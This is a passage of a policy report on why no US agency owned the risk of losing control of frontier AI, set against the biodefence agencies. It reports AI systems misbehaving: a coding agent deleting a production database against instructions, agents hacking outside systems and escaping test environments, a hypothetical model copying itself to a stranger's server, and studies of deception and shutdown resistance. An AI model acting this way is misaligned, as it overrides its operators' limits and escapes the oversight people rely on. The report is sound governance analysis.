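# Why no US agency was responsible for the risk of losing control of AI

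## What does it mean for an agency to own a risk?

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, became a security concern for the US government in 2023. One danger under discussion is that a person who wants to start an epidemic could ask an AI system how to obtain, grow and release a pathogen. The system would be doing what its user wants, so the harm would begin with the user. Another danger is that a company could give an AI system an ordinary task and, without anyone intending harm, the system could take steps nobody asked for and the people in charge could be unable to restrain it or switch it off.

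The government already had offices, laboratories and budgets for dealing with biological weapons, but it had no agency whose job was to deal with an AI system acting against its operators' wishes. How much this difference mattered depends on what the two dangers are and what an agency needs before we can fairly call it responsible for either.

### Biological misuse, misaligned AI and loss of control

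Biological misuse occurs when a person uses AI to help make, obtain or release a biological weapon. Loss of control occurs when people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop an AI system whose actions they do not want. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey written for governments, lists biological weapons under malicious use, along with scams and cyberattacks, and loss of control under malfunctions, along with ordinary unreliability.

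The line between them is blurred. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone could design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, whether from malice or from a belief that people ought to have less control over such systems. An out-of-control system could also cause an epidemic. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, collects twelve concrete loss-of-control scenarios from the literature, two of which are engineered pandemics. A health agency would have to respond to a pandemic whatever its cause, but that does not make the agency responsible for keeping the AI system under control beforehand.

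Many accounts of loss of control begin with misaligned AI, an AI system that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe a small example in which researchers trained an AI agent (a system that acts towards a goal rather than only answering questions) to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot instead of collecting the coin, which did not show during training because both goals led to the same behaviour.

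That agent was misaligned but entirely under control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system that robustly pursues what its developers intend will stay controllable, but that a system that does not may still be controllable if the safeguards around it are good enough. It adds that researchers dispute whether safeguards can ever be good enough for a highly capable system. Stix and colleagues allow that a malfunction with no unintended aim behind it could also set off a loss of control, so misalignment is only one possible cause. An agency could therefore fund excellent alignment research and still not know how to respond if a system stopped obeying.

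The evidence that today's AI could cause a loss of control is limited. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 empirical studies of eight properties that writers on the subject regard as necessary for one, including strategic deception, resistance to shutdown and the ability of a model to copy itself to new machines. They graded the evidence overall as "weakly plausible", which is not an estimate of probability. The supporting results come mostly from artificial settings, and no study scored well on whether its findings would hold in real use. The studies covered only models available up to mid-2025, which were a generation behind the newest models by the time the paper came out.

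### Where the published definitions differ

Lawmakers have started to use the term "loss of control", although *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) notes that it still has no generally agreed definition. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that frontier AI developers must report, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists it as one of four systemic risks.

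Stix and colleagues mention a 2025 case in which an AI coding system wiped a production database, the live data a business runs on, after its user had explicitly told it to change nothing. Whether that was a loss of control depends on which of the competing definitions one uses.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". A deleted database would rarely qualify, because the stakes are too small. The definition does not depend on how hard it is to regain control.

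*AI Loss of Control Risk*, by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, treats reversibility as central to loss of control. It describes a hypothetical state in which a system has departed so far from its authorised constraints that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the unwanted outcomes. On that reading, if the firm can restore its data from backups, the operator has reverted the outcome and the case does not count as loss of control. Otherwise it arguably does, though the sum at stake is the same.

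Stix and colleagues gave up on a single threshold and proposed three degrees of loss of control. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios, and kept the twelve that were concrete enough for a cost estimate. "Deviation" covers events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain, and the database belongs in this category. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, which in practice means human extinction. They drew the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. This is an inflation-adjusted version of a threshold from 2011, when the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion.

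It helps that this threshold came from the government, but the measurement behind the scheme is weaker. The degrees are supposed to reflect both how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt, but the scheme uses the same cost estimate to measure both, so the two scales are the same. The paper acknowledges that economic damage may not be the ideal proxy.

Stix and colleagues showed that the two definitions based on the broadest consultation also conflict. The European code defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct ...", which includes the database case. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes it. That wording left it unclear whether a case would count as loss of control if recovery were possible but enormously costly. The 2026 edition, which Gruetzemacher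 quotes, resolved this by including systems for which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, kept the older phrase and includes cases in which people passively hand over control and no system resists them.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, has the widest definition. It requires only that a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, this covers both the database case and a chatbot that gives a long answer when asked for a short one.

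These differences determine how much an agency would be responsible for. Under the Senate wording, it would be responsible for nearly every software fault that involves AI. If it covered only the strict kind, it would have nothing to handle until it was too late to act. The definition used here lies in between. It requires that people have lost the reliable means of constraining, correcting or stopping the system, but the loss need not be permanent or catastrophic. It covers an agent that keeps running on servers its operators cannot reach, even if it has done little damage so far, but not a coding agent that its user can switch off, whatever that agent has deleted. Growing dependence on AI counts only once people want to stop a system and find they cannot.

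### Six marks of an owner

An agency owns a risk when it has the mission, money, staff and authority to deal with it, and is accountable if it fails. Readers can check for ownership using six criteria.

| Mark | What counts | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | A law or presidential directive that gives the agency the job of reducing this risk | A mention in a speech or a list of concerns |
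| Its own appropriation | Money from Congress for this work | Funds borrowed from another programme |
| Expert staff | Employees who know the subject and stay | A few people on loan for a year |
| Means of testing | Facilities, methods and access to look for the danger directly | Reading what developers publish about their own tests |
| Response plan | A written plan for this event, with the power to carry it out | A general emergency plan that leaves it out |
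| A named official | One person whom the President or Congress can hold to account | A committee in which everyone shares the blame |

This list is a working test with no legal standing, and someone else might draw it up differently. Some of the marks also matter more than others. An agency can do a good deal on borrowed money for a year or two, but one with no mission will probably drop the subject as soon as something more urgent comes up. Several agencies can also share ownership of a risk, as they do for biological weapons, so it is useful to ask which parts no agency owns.

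Civil aviation shows how owning a risk differs from working on it. Congress made the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responsible by law for the safety of civil aircraft, and funds it every year. Its engineers and inspectors certify aircraft designs, and it can ground an aircraft model, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes. Its acting head then had to explain to Congress how the agency came to approve the aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and issues recommendations, which the FAA may decline. NASA does research that makes flying safer, but Congress does not call it to account when an airliner's design proves faulty.

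Coordinating work on a risk is also different from owning the risk, though the two are easy to confuse because coordination happens so close to the President. The National Security Council staff in the White House can bring departments together, settle who does what and press them for results. But they run no laboratories and employ no inspectors, so they cannot supply the people for a task if no department has them.

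An agency can own a risk and still handle it badly. The FAA had left much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. But because the FAA owned the risk, everyone knew after the crashes that it had to account for certifying the plane.

### How work reaches an agency

A US agency gets its work from statutes, presidential directives and appropriations. A statute is a law that Congress passes and the President usually signs. It can create an agency, set its mission and give it power over private parties, such as the power to inspect a plant, demand records or impose a fine. It stays in force until Congress repeals it, unless it has an expiry date.

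A presidential directive, such as an executive order or a national security memorandum, is an instruction from the President to the executive branch. Because it needs no vote, a president can issue one quickly, and the next president can withdraw it just as quickly. The October 2023 executive order on AI was withdrawn this way in January 2025.

An appropriation is a law that provides money, usually for one year. The Constitution forbids any payment from the Treasury without one. Congress commonly sets up a programme in one law and pays for it in another, so an agency may have a statutory mission and no money to carry it out. The Antideficiency Act bars officials from spending or committing more than Congress has provided.

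Many of the jobs that matter for AI came as taskings. A tasking is an instruction from the President or Congress that names an official, a job and usually a deadline. A tasking in a presidential directive brings no new money. Executive orders normally include a clause that makes them "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the agency must use its existing staff and funds, within legal limits on moving money between purposes. It can reassign staff to AI only if it already has a programme to draw them from, such as a biology programme with biologists who can take on the work.

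A presidential directive cannot give an agency legal power over people or companies outside the government. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Similarly, a president can tell an agency to develop tests for dangerous behaviour in AI models, but the agency needs an existing statute that allows it to make an unwilling company hand over a model for testing, or to shut one down.

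A tasking can therefore give an agency the first of the six marks, a mission, and perhaps the last, a named official, but often only temporarily. If the job is to write a report within 180 days, it ends when the official submits it. Without a continuing mission and money of its own, the agency has little reason to keep the people who wrote the report.

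## Which agencies already dealt with biological weapons?

Several US agencies were responsible for biological weapons long before chatbots became a concern. Much of the system dates from the months after letters containing anthrax spores killed five people and infected seventeen others in autumn 2001. Congress and successive presidents divided the work according to what each department already did. Homeland Security took on detection, the military protected its troops, the health department handled medicines and laboratory safety, and the FBI pursued suspects.

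### The agencies and their powers

The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (the CWMD Office), in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), was the obvious place to take a question about AI and weapons. The department set it up in December 2017 by merging existing functions, and put the head of its nuclear detection office in charge (Crews, 2017, *DHS Forms Office to Coordinate Efforts Against Weapons of Mass Destruction*). Congress established the office in law a year later. PolicyRisk's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office* (2026), a summary of that law, describes the office as the lead DHS organisation for detecting and preventing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks.

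Most of the office's work was practical. According to DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics*, it ran 1,020 operations, training events and exercises in 2025, mainly for police, firefighters and local officials. It also ran BioWatch, which samples the air in 32 metropolitan areas for signs of a biological attack. The office had no power to regulate anyone, but it had weapons experts. Assistant Secretary Mary Ellen Callahan, who led it in 2024, told Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that it held the department's expertise on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. She said it already used AI to improve its detectors and to look for signs of outbreaks.

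A 1993 law told the Secretary of Defense to make a single office responsible for coordinating the department's Chemical and Biological Defense Program, two years after US troops fought Iraq, which had chemical and biological weapons. The program develops and buys detectors, protective suits, vaccines and treatments for the armed forces. It can call on the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where researchers work with some of the most dangerous viruses known. Those researchers could judge whether a chatbot's advice about biological weapons would work in practice, but the program exists to protect troops and has no authority over civilian technology.

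The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has the widest role. A 2006 law created an assistant secretary for preparedness and response, along with an agency that pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs that have no ordinary market. The assistant secretary's office now also runs the national stockpile of emergency medicines. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), another part of HHS, shares control of dangerous pathogens with the Agriculture Department. Under a 2002 law, a laboratory that wants to keep any of more than sixty listed pathogens and toxins must register and admit inspectors, and the FBI checks the background of everyone with access. These rules give the government real power over private parties, but they apply only to those who hold the organisms, so they don't cover a company whose AI model can explain how to grow one.

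Three of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories work mainly on nuclear weapons: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which Congress created within the department in 1999, oversees them. The three labs also have biologists, and Los Alamos and Livermore built the air-sampling system that BioWatch grew out of. Few other sites have weapons scientists, biologists, supercomputers and staff with security clearances.

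Their legal mission is clearer for nuclear weapons than for biological ones, and the government's later instructions on AI reflected that difference. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) reports that the 2024 presidential memorandum on AI and national security directed the nuclear agency to lead the testing of AI models for nuclear and radiological risk, but to coordinate assessments across the government for chemical and biological risk. Callahan told Nover that her office concentrated on chemical and biological threats partly because the Energy Department was writing its own classified report on nuclear ones.

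DHS also has a biological laboratory, the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center at Fort Detrick. It belongs to the department's Science and Technology Directorate and was never part of the CWMD Office. Its scientists study how dangerous biological agents behave and analyse evidence for the FBI.

The FBI investigates anyone suspected of trying to make or use a biological weapon. The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 makes it a federal crime to develop, acquire or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The Act also covers attempts and conspiracies, so the FBI can step in before a weapon exists. In 2006 the FBI combined this work in a Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate. The FBI has a coordinator in every field office who is supposed to know the local universities, hospitals and laboratories.

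Congress created the newest body, the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, in December 2022, and it opened the following summer. It advises the President and coordinates the departments' work on natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks. Like the National Security Council staff, it could press the departments for answers about an alarming AI model but would need their people to do the work.

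### A warning about a chatbot

If a researcher had warned the government in 2023 that a commercial chatbot was giving accurate, hard-to-find advice on growing the anthrax bacterium, the CWMD Office could have made the first assessment. Its specialists would have needed to check whether the advice was correct and whether someone could have found it in a library with enough patience. They would also have asked which step of making a weapon it helped with, since advice on a step that people already manage adds little danger.

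If the specialists disagreed, the government could have turned to a laboratory. Experienced microbiologists can settle many such disagreements by comparing the chatbot's answers with methods they know, without touching a live pathogen. For questions that require a live pathogen, the DHS centre and the Army institute at Fort Detrick both had secure laboratories and trained staff. Livermore or Los Alamos could have asked the model many questions to check whether the first alarming answer was a fluke.

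Federal rules restricted some of what an attacker would still have to obtain. The anthrax bacterium is on the government's list, so a registered laboratory may pass it only to another registered holder, with approval, and inspectors can check its records. The Commerce Department could block exports of certain pathogens and equipment. Controls on companies that make DNA to order were much weaker. Voluntary HHS guidance from 2010 asked them to screen customers and sequences and to call the nearest FBI weapons coordinator about a suspicious order. Many of the large companies did so.

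If the warning had come with a name, the FBI could have opened an investigation, obtained search warrants and made an arrest.

None of these agencies could have made the AI company change or withdraw the chatbot. Callahan told Nover that her office had plenty of legal tools, including export controls, rules on technology transfer and criminal law, and that DHS was not asking for new powers at that stage. She thought companies that broke their voluntary safety commitments might also face civil penalties. But these tools mostly apply to the people and goods around a model. Officials would have had to ask the company to fix the model itself, and they would have needed its consent to test anything beyond the public version.

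Even so, the government could have done a lot with the warning. Callahan described her office's approach as "pathway defeat", or finding points between an idea and a finished weapon where someone can stop the attacker. She pointed out that physically making these weapons remains hard. Even an agency that knows little about AI can use that difficulty, because a person who has learned a method from a chatbot still needs organisms, equipment and somewhere to work.

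### Fragmented biodefence

In this example, the problem would also have passed between several agencies, none of which was responsible for following the warning from beginning to end. The CWMD Office would have started the assessment, another part of DHS or another department would have run the laboratory, HHS would have dealt with registered suppliers, and the FBI would have handled the suspect.

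Outside reviewers had criticised this division of responsibility for more than a decade. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, counted more than two dozen presidential appointees with some responsibility for biodefence. It found no person or body with responsibility, authority and accountability for overseeing the whole effort.

In 2015, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, then called the Blue Ribbon Study Panel, similarly blamed a lack of central leadership for many of the weaknesses it found. Former senator Joe Lieberman and Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, chaired the private panel of former officials and politicians. It recommended putting the Vice President in charge, with a single budget for all the departments involved, since departments can easily ignore a coordinator who has no influence over spending.

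In 2018 a national biodefence strategy put the Secretary of HHS in charge of a steering committee of departments. GAO reviewed the arrangement in 2020 and found that the committee had not worked out how its members would make joint decisions, or who would enforce them if a department had to shift money to a shared priority. In 2022 GAO added HHS's leadership of public health emergencies to its list of government activities at high risk of failure, citing problems that had persisted through several emergencies, including Covid-19. Later that year a new strategy moved the job of coordinating biodefence to the President's national security adviser.

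Some of the division makes sense, because soldiers may need vaccines that civilians do not, and doctors might be slower to report unusual cases to a health agency that also ran criminal investigations. GAO and the Commission mainly objected that nobody above the departments could set priorities and settle disputes. That is a serious fault, but it differs from having nobody to do the work, since a department can still inspect a laboratory or test a vaccine while its leaders argue over strategy.

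### What happened to the CWMD Office

The CWMD Office was supposed to reduce the fragmentation, at least inside DHS, but it was in trouble early. HSToday's *Bipartisan Bicameral Homeland Security Committee Leaders Press DHS on Reported Changes* describes a letter in which leading members of Congress wrote, during President Trump's first term, that the office might be struggling with its mission. They were responding to a *Los Angeles Times* report that DHS had quietly cut or dismantled several counterterrorism programmes. The report was based on interviews with more than thirty current and former employees and contractors.

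The office's legal authority was also temporary. It came from a 2018 law and ran out after five years, in December 2023, less than two months after that October's executive order on AI. According to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*, Senator Rand Paul held up the renewal. Federal News Network's *DHS to offer ‘lifeboat’ reassignments to employees in expiring CWMD office* reported that DHS had prepared to move the staff elsewhere if the authority ended. Congress kept the office going with short extensions in spending laws. Its staff therefore worked on AI without knowing how long the office would last, which probably did not help it recruit specialists.

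In 2025 the second Trump administration proposed breaking up the office. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026) explains how Congress agreed. Since fiscal year 2007, spending laws have barred DHS from using its general reorganisation power unless Congress explicitly allows it. A 2022 exception had let the department move some of the office's functions. The administration asked for a wider exception to dismantle the office completely, and Congress included one in the 2026 spending law. The Senate passed its version of that law, the *Homeland Security and Further Additional Continuing Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026), on 27 March 2026.

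A rival bill from Representative Andy Ogles would have extended the office's authority to 28 February 2027, according to Congress.wiki's *Preserving Counterterrorism Capabilities Act of 2026* (2026). The page records no progress after the day he introduced it.

*Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's explanatory statement for the spending law, specifies where each function goes. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, receives more than half of the money.

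| What the CWMD Office did | Where the work went |
|---|---|
| Assessed CBRN risks, planned the detection system and ran the biosurveillance centre | The Secretary's office |
| Trained responders, helped cities detect radioactive material and supported biological detection | FEMA |
| Developed detectors and forensic methods | Science and Technology Directorate |
| Supported radiation monitors at borders and ports | Customs and Border Protection |
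| Bought portable detectors | Customs and Border Protection, the Transportation Security Administration, the Coast Guard and the Secret Service |

The same statement directs the Secretary to appoint a department-wide coordinator from the senior civil service and, within 90 days, to tell Congress how DHS will ensure "no degradation" of the office's former functions. In *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, a commentary on chemical security, Coyle (2026) thinks some of the moves are sensible. For instance, FEMA already ran much of the department's training, and the CWMD Office's former training manager had reported that her group had moved there. But he expects the work to lose influence now that a coordinator has replaced an assistant secretary.

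The office had therefore ceased to exist as a working organisation by late 2026, although it still appeared in law and in budget records. In May Coyle pointed out that its founding statute still described an office under an assistant secretary, and urged Congress to rewrite the statute. A White House budget office file, OMB (2026), still listed an operating account in the office's name on 30 August, but the account held money from the previous year's spending law that remained available through fiscal 2026. The Congressional Research Service confirmed in August that the new spending law contained no appropriation for the office.

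It is harder to tell how much capability the country lost. *Peters Report Finds Trump Administration Has Dismantled Critical Counterterrorism Infrastructure*, a press release from the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, says that DHS removed more than 1,300 people from units that deal with terrorism and that the administration weakened preparedness for weapons of mass destruction. The release is partisan, and its figure covers far more than biology. Biological detection has continued in some form. *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say* (Graham, 2026) reported in September that officials in the Science and Technology Directorate were rethinking how the department detects biological agents.

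### How far biological misuse had an owner

In 2023 biological misuse clearly met three of the six marks of ownership. Several agencies had missions set by law. Those laws didn't need to mention AI to cover an attacker who used it, because making a biological weapon is a crime whatever tools the person uses. Congress paid for the work every year. The agencies employed microbiologists, physicians, weapons specialists and investigators, many of them in permanent posts.

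Government laboratories had only part of what they needed for testing. They could find out whether a method for growing a pathogen worked, which few private organisations could do safely, but they had no right to examine an unreleased AI model. Still, most of what they lacked was access, which a willing company could give them. They already had secure facilities and trained staff, which take years to develop.

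The federal government's response plans also included an annex on biological incidents, which gave HHS the lead on public health and the FBI the lead on the criminal investigation. It would have applied to an epidemic that began with an AI model's advice, but it gave nobody the power to take the model offline.

No single official below the President was responsible for all the work on biological weapons. The Secretary of HHS was responsible for medicines and the FBI director for investigations. The new White House pandemic office might have grown into the broader role, but by the spring of 2025 news organisations were reporting that it had almost no staff. A year later, DHS also lost its assistant secretary for weapons of mass destruction.

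Several agencies were therefore each responsible for part of the problem of biological misuse, but the leadership above them was weak and nobody controlled the AI model itself. The CWMD Office was still open in 2023, when the government first had to decide who should look into AI and biological weapons, and the worst damage to the office did not come until 2026. Without it, officials could have taken the question to HHS, the FBI or a national laboratory.

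## Why did no agency fit an AI system acting on its own?

The agencies that dealt with biological weapons could act on a warning about a chatbot because they already had powers over suspects, pathogens and laboratories. If an AI system inside a private company starts acting against its operators' wishes, there may be no suspect, pathogen or laboratory. A federal security agency generally can't use its powers until something brings the matter within its legal remit, such as a crime or a threat to a government network.

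| Candidate | Main trigger | Would a misaligned system inside a private US company meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | A threat to critical infrastructure or civilian government networks | Partly, but CISA could only offer help |
| FBI | A federal crime or a foreign threat | Only if a person at the company had criminal intent, or while the culprit was unknown |
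| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce Department | A need for measurements or standards | Yes, but NIST cannot compel anyone |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce Department | An export, including access by a foreign national | Only if foreigners could get at the model |
| Energy Department | Nuclear material or nuclear weapons secrets | Not unless the model handled such secrets |
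| Defense Department | A military threat, or a fault in its own systems | Only if the military used the system |
| Intelligence agencies | Foreign activity, or a threat to classified networks | Not without one of these |
| National Security Council staff | The President's interest | Yes, but the staff cannot carry out the work |

### How far each agency could go

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, probably came closest to fitting. It helps the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, defend their computers. Its chief AI officer, Lisa Einstein, argued in 2024 that AI companies belong to the information technology sector and so count as critical infrastructure, according to FedScoop's *CISA official* (2024). CISA brought AI companies into its partnership with industry and held two exercises on AI security incidents that year. But it can give orders only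 to civilian federal agencies, and a private company may decline its help. CISA also designed that help for organisations under attack, whereas the threat from an AI system acting on its own would come from the company's own product.

The FBI has much stronger powers, including search warrants and arrests, but they depend on a crime or a foreign threat. In September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley questioned FBI director Kash Patel about AI agents from several companies that had broken into outside systems during tests. Patel replied that the bureau needed to pursue people who created rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). He added that it should not punish people who lawfully built something that a criminal then altered. Neither category covers a model that breaks into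 systems without having been built for crime or altered by a criminal.

The Commerce Department had two candidates. NIST, which develops measurements and standards and housed the AI Safety Institute, could study an unreleased model only with the company's consent. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, had more power. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal survey, explains that showing controlled software to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. The bureau can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement.

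In June 2026 the bureau sent such a letter to the AI company Anthropic about its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), an account by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to cut off every foreign national without a licence, including its own foreign employees. It could not check its users' nationalities in time, so it shut down both models for everyone. The Commerce Secretary withdrew the controls almost 20 days later.

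The bureau had in effect switched off a commercial AI model. But it acted because researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and write code to exploit them, so it was worried about what people might do with the model. The letter also worked only because foreigners had access. A company that let only Americans use a misaligned model would not need an export licence. In August five senators asked the administration which agencies were responsible for evaluating the risk of AI models and deciding when to restrict them.

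The Energy Department's special powers come from the Atomic Energy Act, which controls nuclear material and makes information about nuclear weapons secret even if a private person produces it. A model that produced a nuclear weapon design could fall under the act. But the act does not cover a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, just because the model is hard to control. LawAI ranks the act among the less promising powers for overseeing AI. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat the act as a precedent for classifying AI research, but argue that Congress would have to grant the authority.

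The Defense Department already had a policy on one kind of loss of control. Its directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires designers to minimise the chance and consequences of failures that lead to unintended attacks. The directive covers only the military's own weapons, and the law generally keeps troops out of domestic law enforcement.

Intelligence agencies mainly look abroad. The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA police powers and any role in internal security. The National Security Agency (NSA) protects classified networks, so an AI agent loose on one of them would be its responsibility. Intelligence officials also came to see the danger largely as one to their own networks. ExecutiveGov's *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape* (2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency's chief information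 officer spoke at a conference about recent escapes from AI companies' test environments. He wanted clear limits on agents inside the intelligence agencies' own network, which connects about 600 organisations.

The National Security Council staff needed no trigger, since they could take up whatever interested the President. But they would still have had to pass the problem to one of these agencies.

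### If a model copied itself to an outside server

Suppose a US company is testing a new model before release. The model finds a password in a file, uses it to log in to a small accounting firm's server, copies itself there and starts running. No one told it to do this, and the company discovers the copy two days later.

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A person who did what the model did would probably have broken this law. But the model cannot be a defendant, and nobody at the company meant to enter the accounting firm's server. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.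 Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the present law for the 2026 break-ins.

Some lawyers disagree. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, told Johnson that after several such incidents a company can no longer claim ignorance of what its models might do. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that the part of the act covering reckless damage could apply to a company that deliberately disabled a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to the outside world. These are good arguments that a company was reckless, but the provision still requires the access itself to be intentional, and a company can know that its model might break into a server without intending it to.

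A conviction would also come long after the event. The act does not require the company to tell anyone about the copy or help remove it. The accounting firm could try to sue, but the act rules out civil claims under it for negligent software design. If the model had copied itself to a server the company rented, there would be no outside victim and probably no offence.

The cyber incident reporting law that Congress passed in 2022 requires the organisation that suffers an incident to report it. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) explains that CISA's planned rules generally cover companies in 16 critical sectors unless they are small businesses. These companies would have to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened. The accounting firm would probably be exempt because of its size. The AI company might have to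 report, because its confidential model had left its control. But the rules were still under White House review on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), so neither company yet had a duty to report under the 2022 law.

The Defense Production Act is a Korean War law that lets the President influence private industry for national defence. Congress has widened the meaning of "national defence" over the years, and the definition the Mercatus Center quotes includes homeland security. The 2023 executive order used the act's power to collect information. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", large general AI models that could pose a serious risk to security or public safety. The order's definition of these models explicitly included ones that could evade human control through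 deception.

LawAI explains that the developers had to report on their training and security, who possessed the weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. The company might therefore have had to mention the copy eventually, since someone else's server now held the weights. But *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer who noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal test would not have had to tell the government. Even after reporting a danger, the company might not have had to act on it. The requirements ended when the order was revoked in January 2025.

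LawAI suggests that the government might go further and use the Defense Production Act to halt work on a dangerous model, by ordering the company to put other work first. But it calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act and thinks it unlikely. An analysis in Lawfare considers whether a president could force companies to submit models for vetting. It includes the act among the possible powers, but dismisses a law on foreign economic emergencies and the Communications Act of 1934.

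After the order was revoked, the company could have found the copy, deleted it and told no one without breaking any of these three federal laws. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had made only 27 public. The complaint gives only the state's side, but if its figures are right, most of these incidents are missing from the public record.

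### What the existing laws assumed

Much of national security law assumes a human adversary whom the government can deter, arrest or sanction. For instance, the president's emergency economic powers apply only to threats that come wholly or substantially from abroad, so a model that an American company built and lost control of at home would not qualify. If a foreign government had stolen the same model, the danger might be the same, but the FBI and the intelligence agencies would have had different powers and a clear reason to act. Wasil and colleagues include this kind of theft among their scenarios, and in one version the thieves then lose control of the model.

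Unlike with anthrax, there was also no dangerous material to guard. A model is a set of files that can run on any suitable computer that its operator, or the model itself, can access. Chips are a partial exception, because the most capable models need large numbers of specialised ones. The government controls the export of these chips but does not monitor them in the same way inside the country. The Future Society, a policy organisation, notes that no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

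The people who understood AI systems best worked for AI companies. The think-tank report *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (CNAS, 2025) describes technical expertise in advanced AI as concentrated in a handful of firms, with the government trying to catch up. The government had employed microbiologists for decades, but few of its staff had trained a frontier model. In November 2026, its specialised AI centre at the Commerce Department still received only $10 million a year and had no permanent head, according to El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*.

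Wasil and colleagues expect company employees to be among the first to notice trouble, but with no agency responsible, the official they told might not know whom to tell next. A senior official might also not see why it mattered that an AI system had become good at AI research, which sounds less alarming than a recipe for a pathogen. CNAS adds that the companies lack the national security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage such risks in the national interest.

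Finally, the harm would begin inside a lawful business. A company needs no federal licence to train or test an AI model, and a June 2026 executive order on AI security explicitly declined to create one, as Spencer Fane notes. Congress had allowed regulators to check aircraft and nuclear reactors before anything went wrong, but had given nobody a similar power over AI models. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair business practices, and LawAI thinks it might try to treat careless AI development as one. But the commission has traditionally protected consumers, and commentators whom LawAI cites call this power an "awkward tool" for national security risks. Alabama's attorney general tried a similar route after the Hugging Face break-in, subpoenaing OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had violated state consumer protection law, according to *OpenAI Under Investigation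 Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* (Kanchwala, 2026).

### Whether loss of control is only a cyber problem

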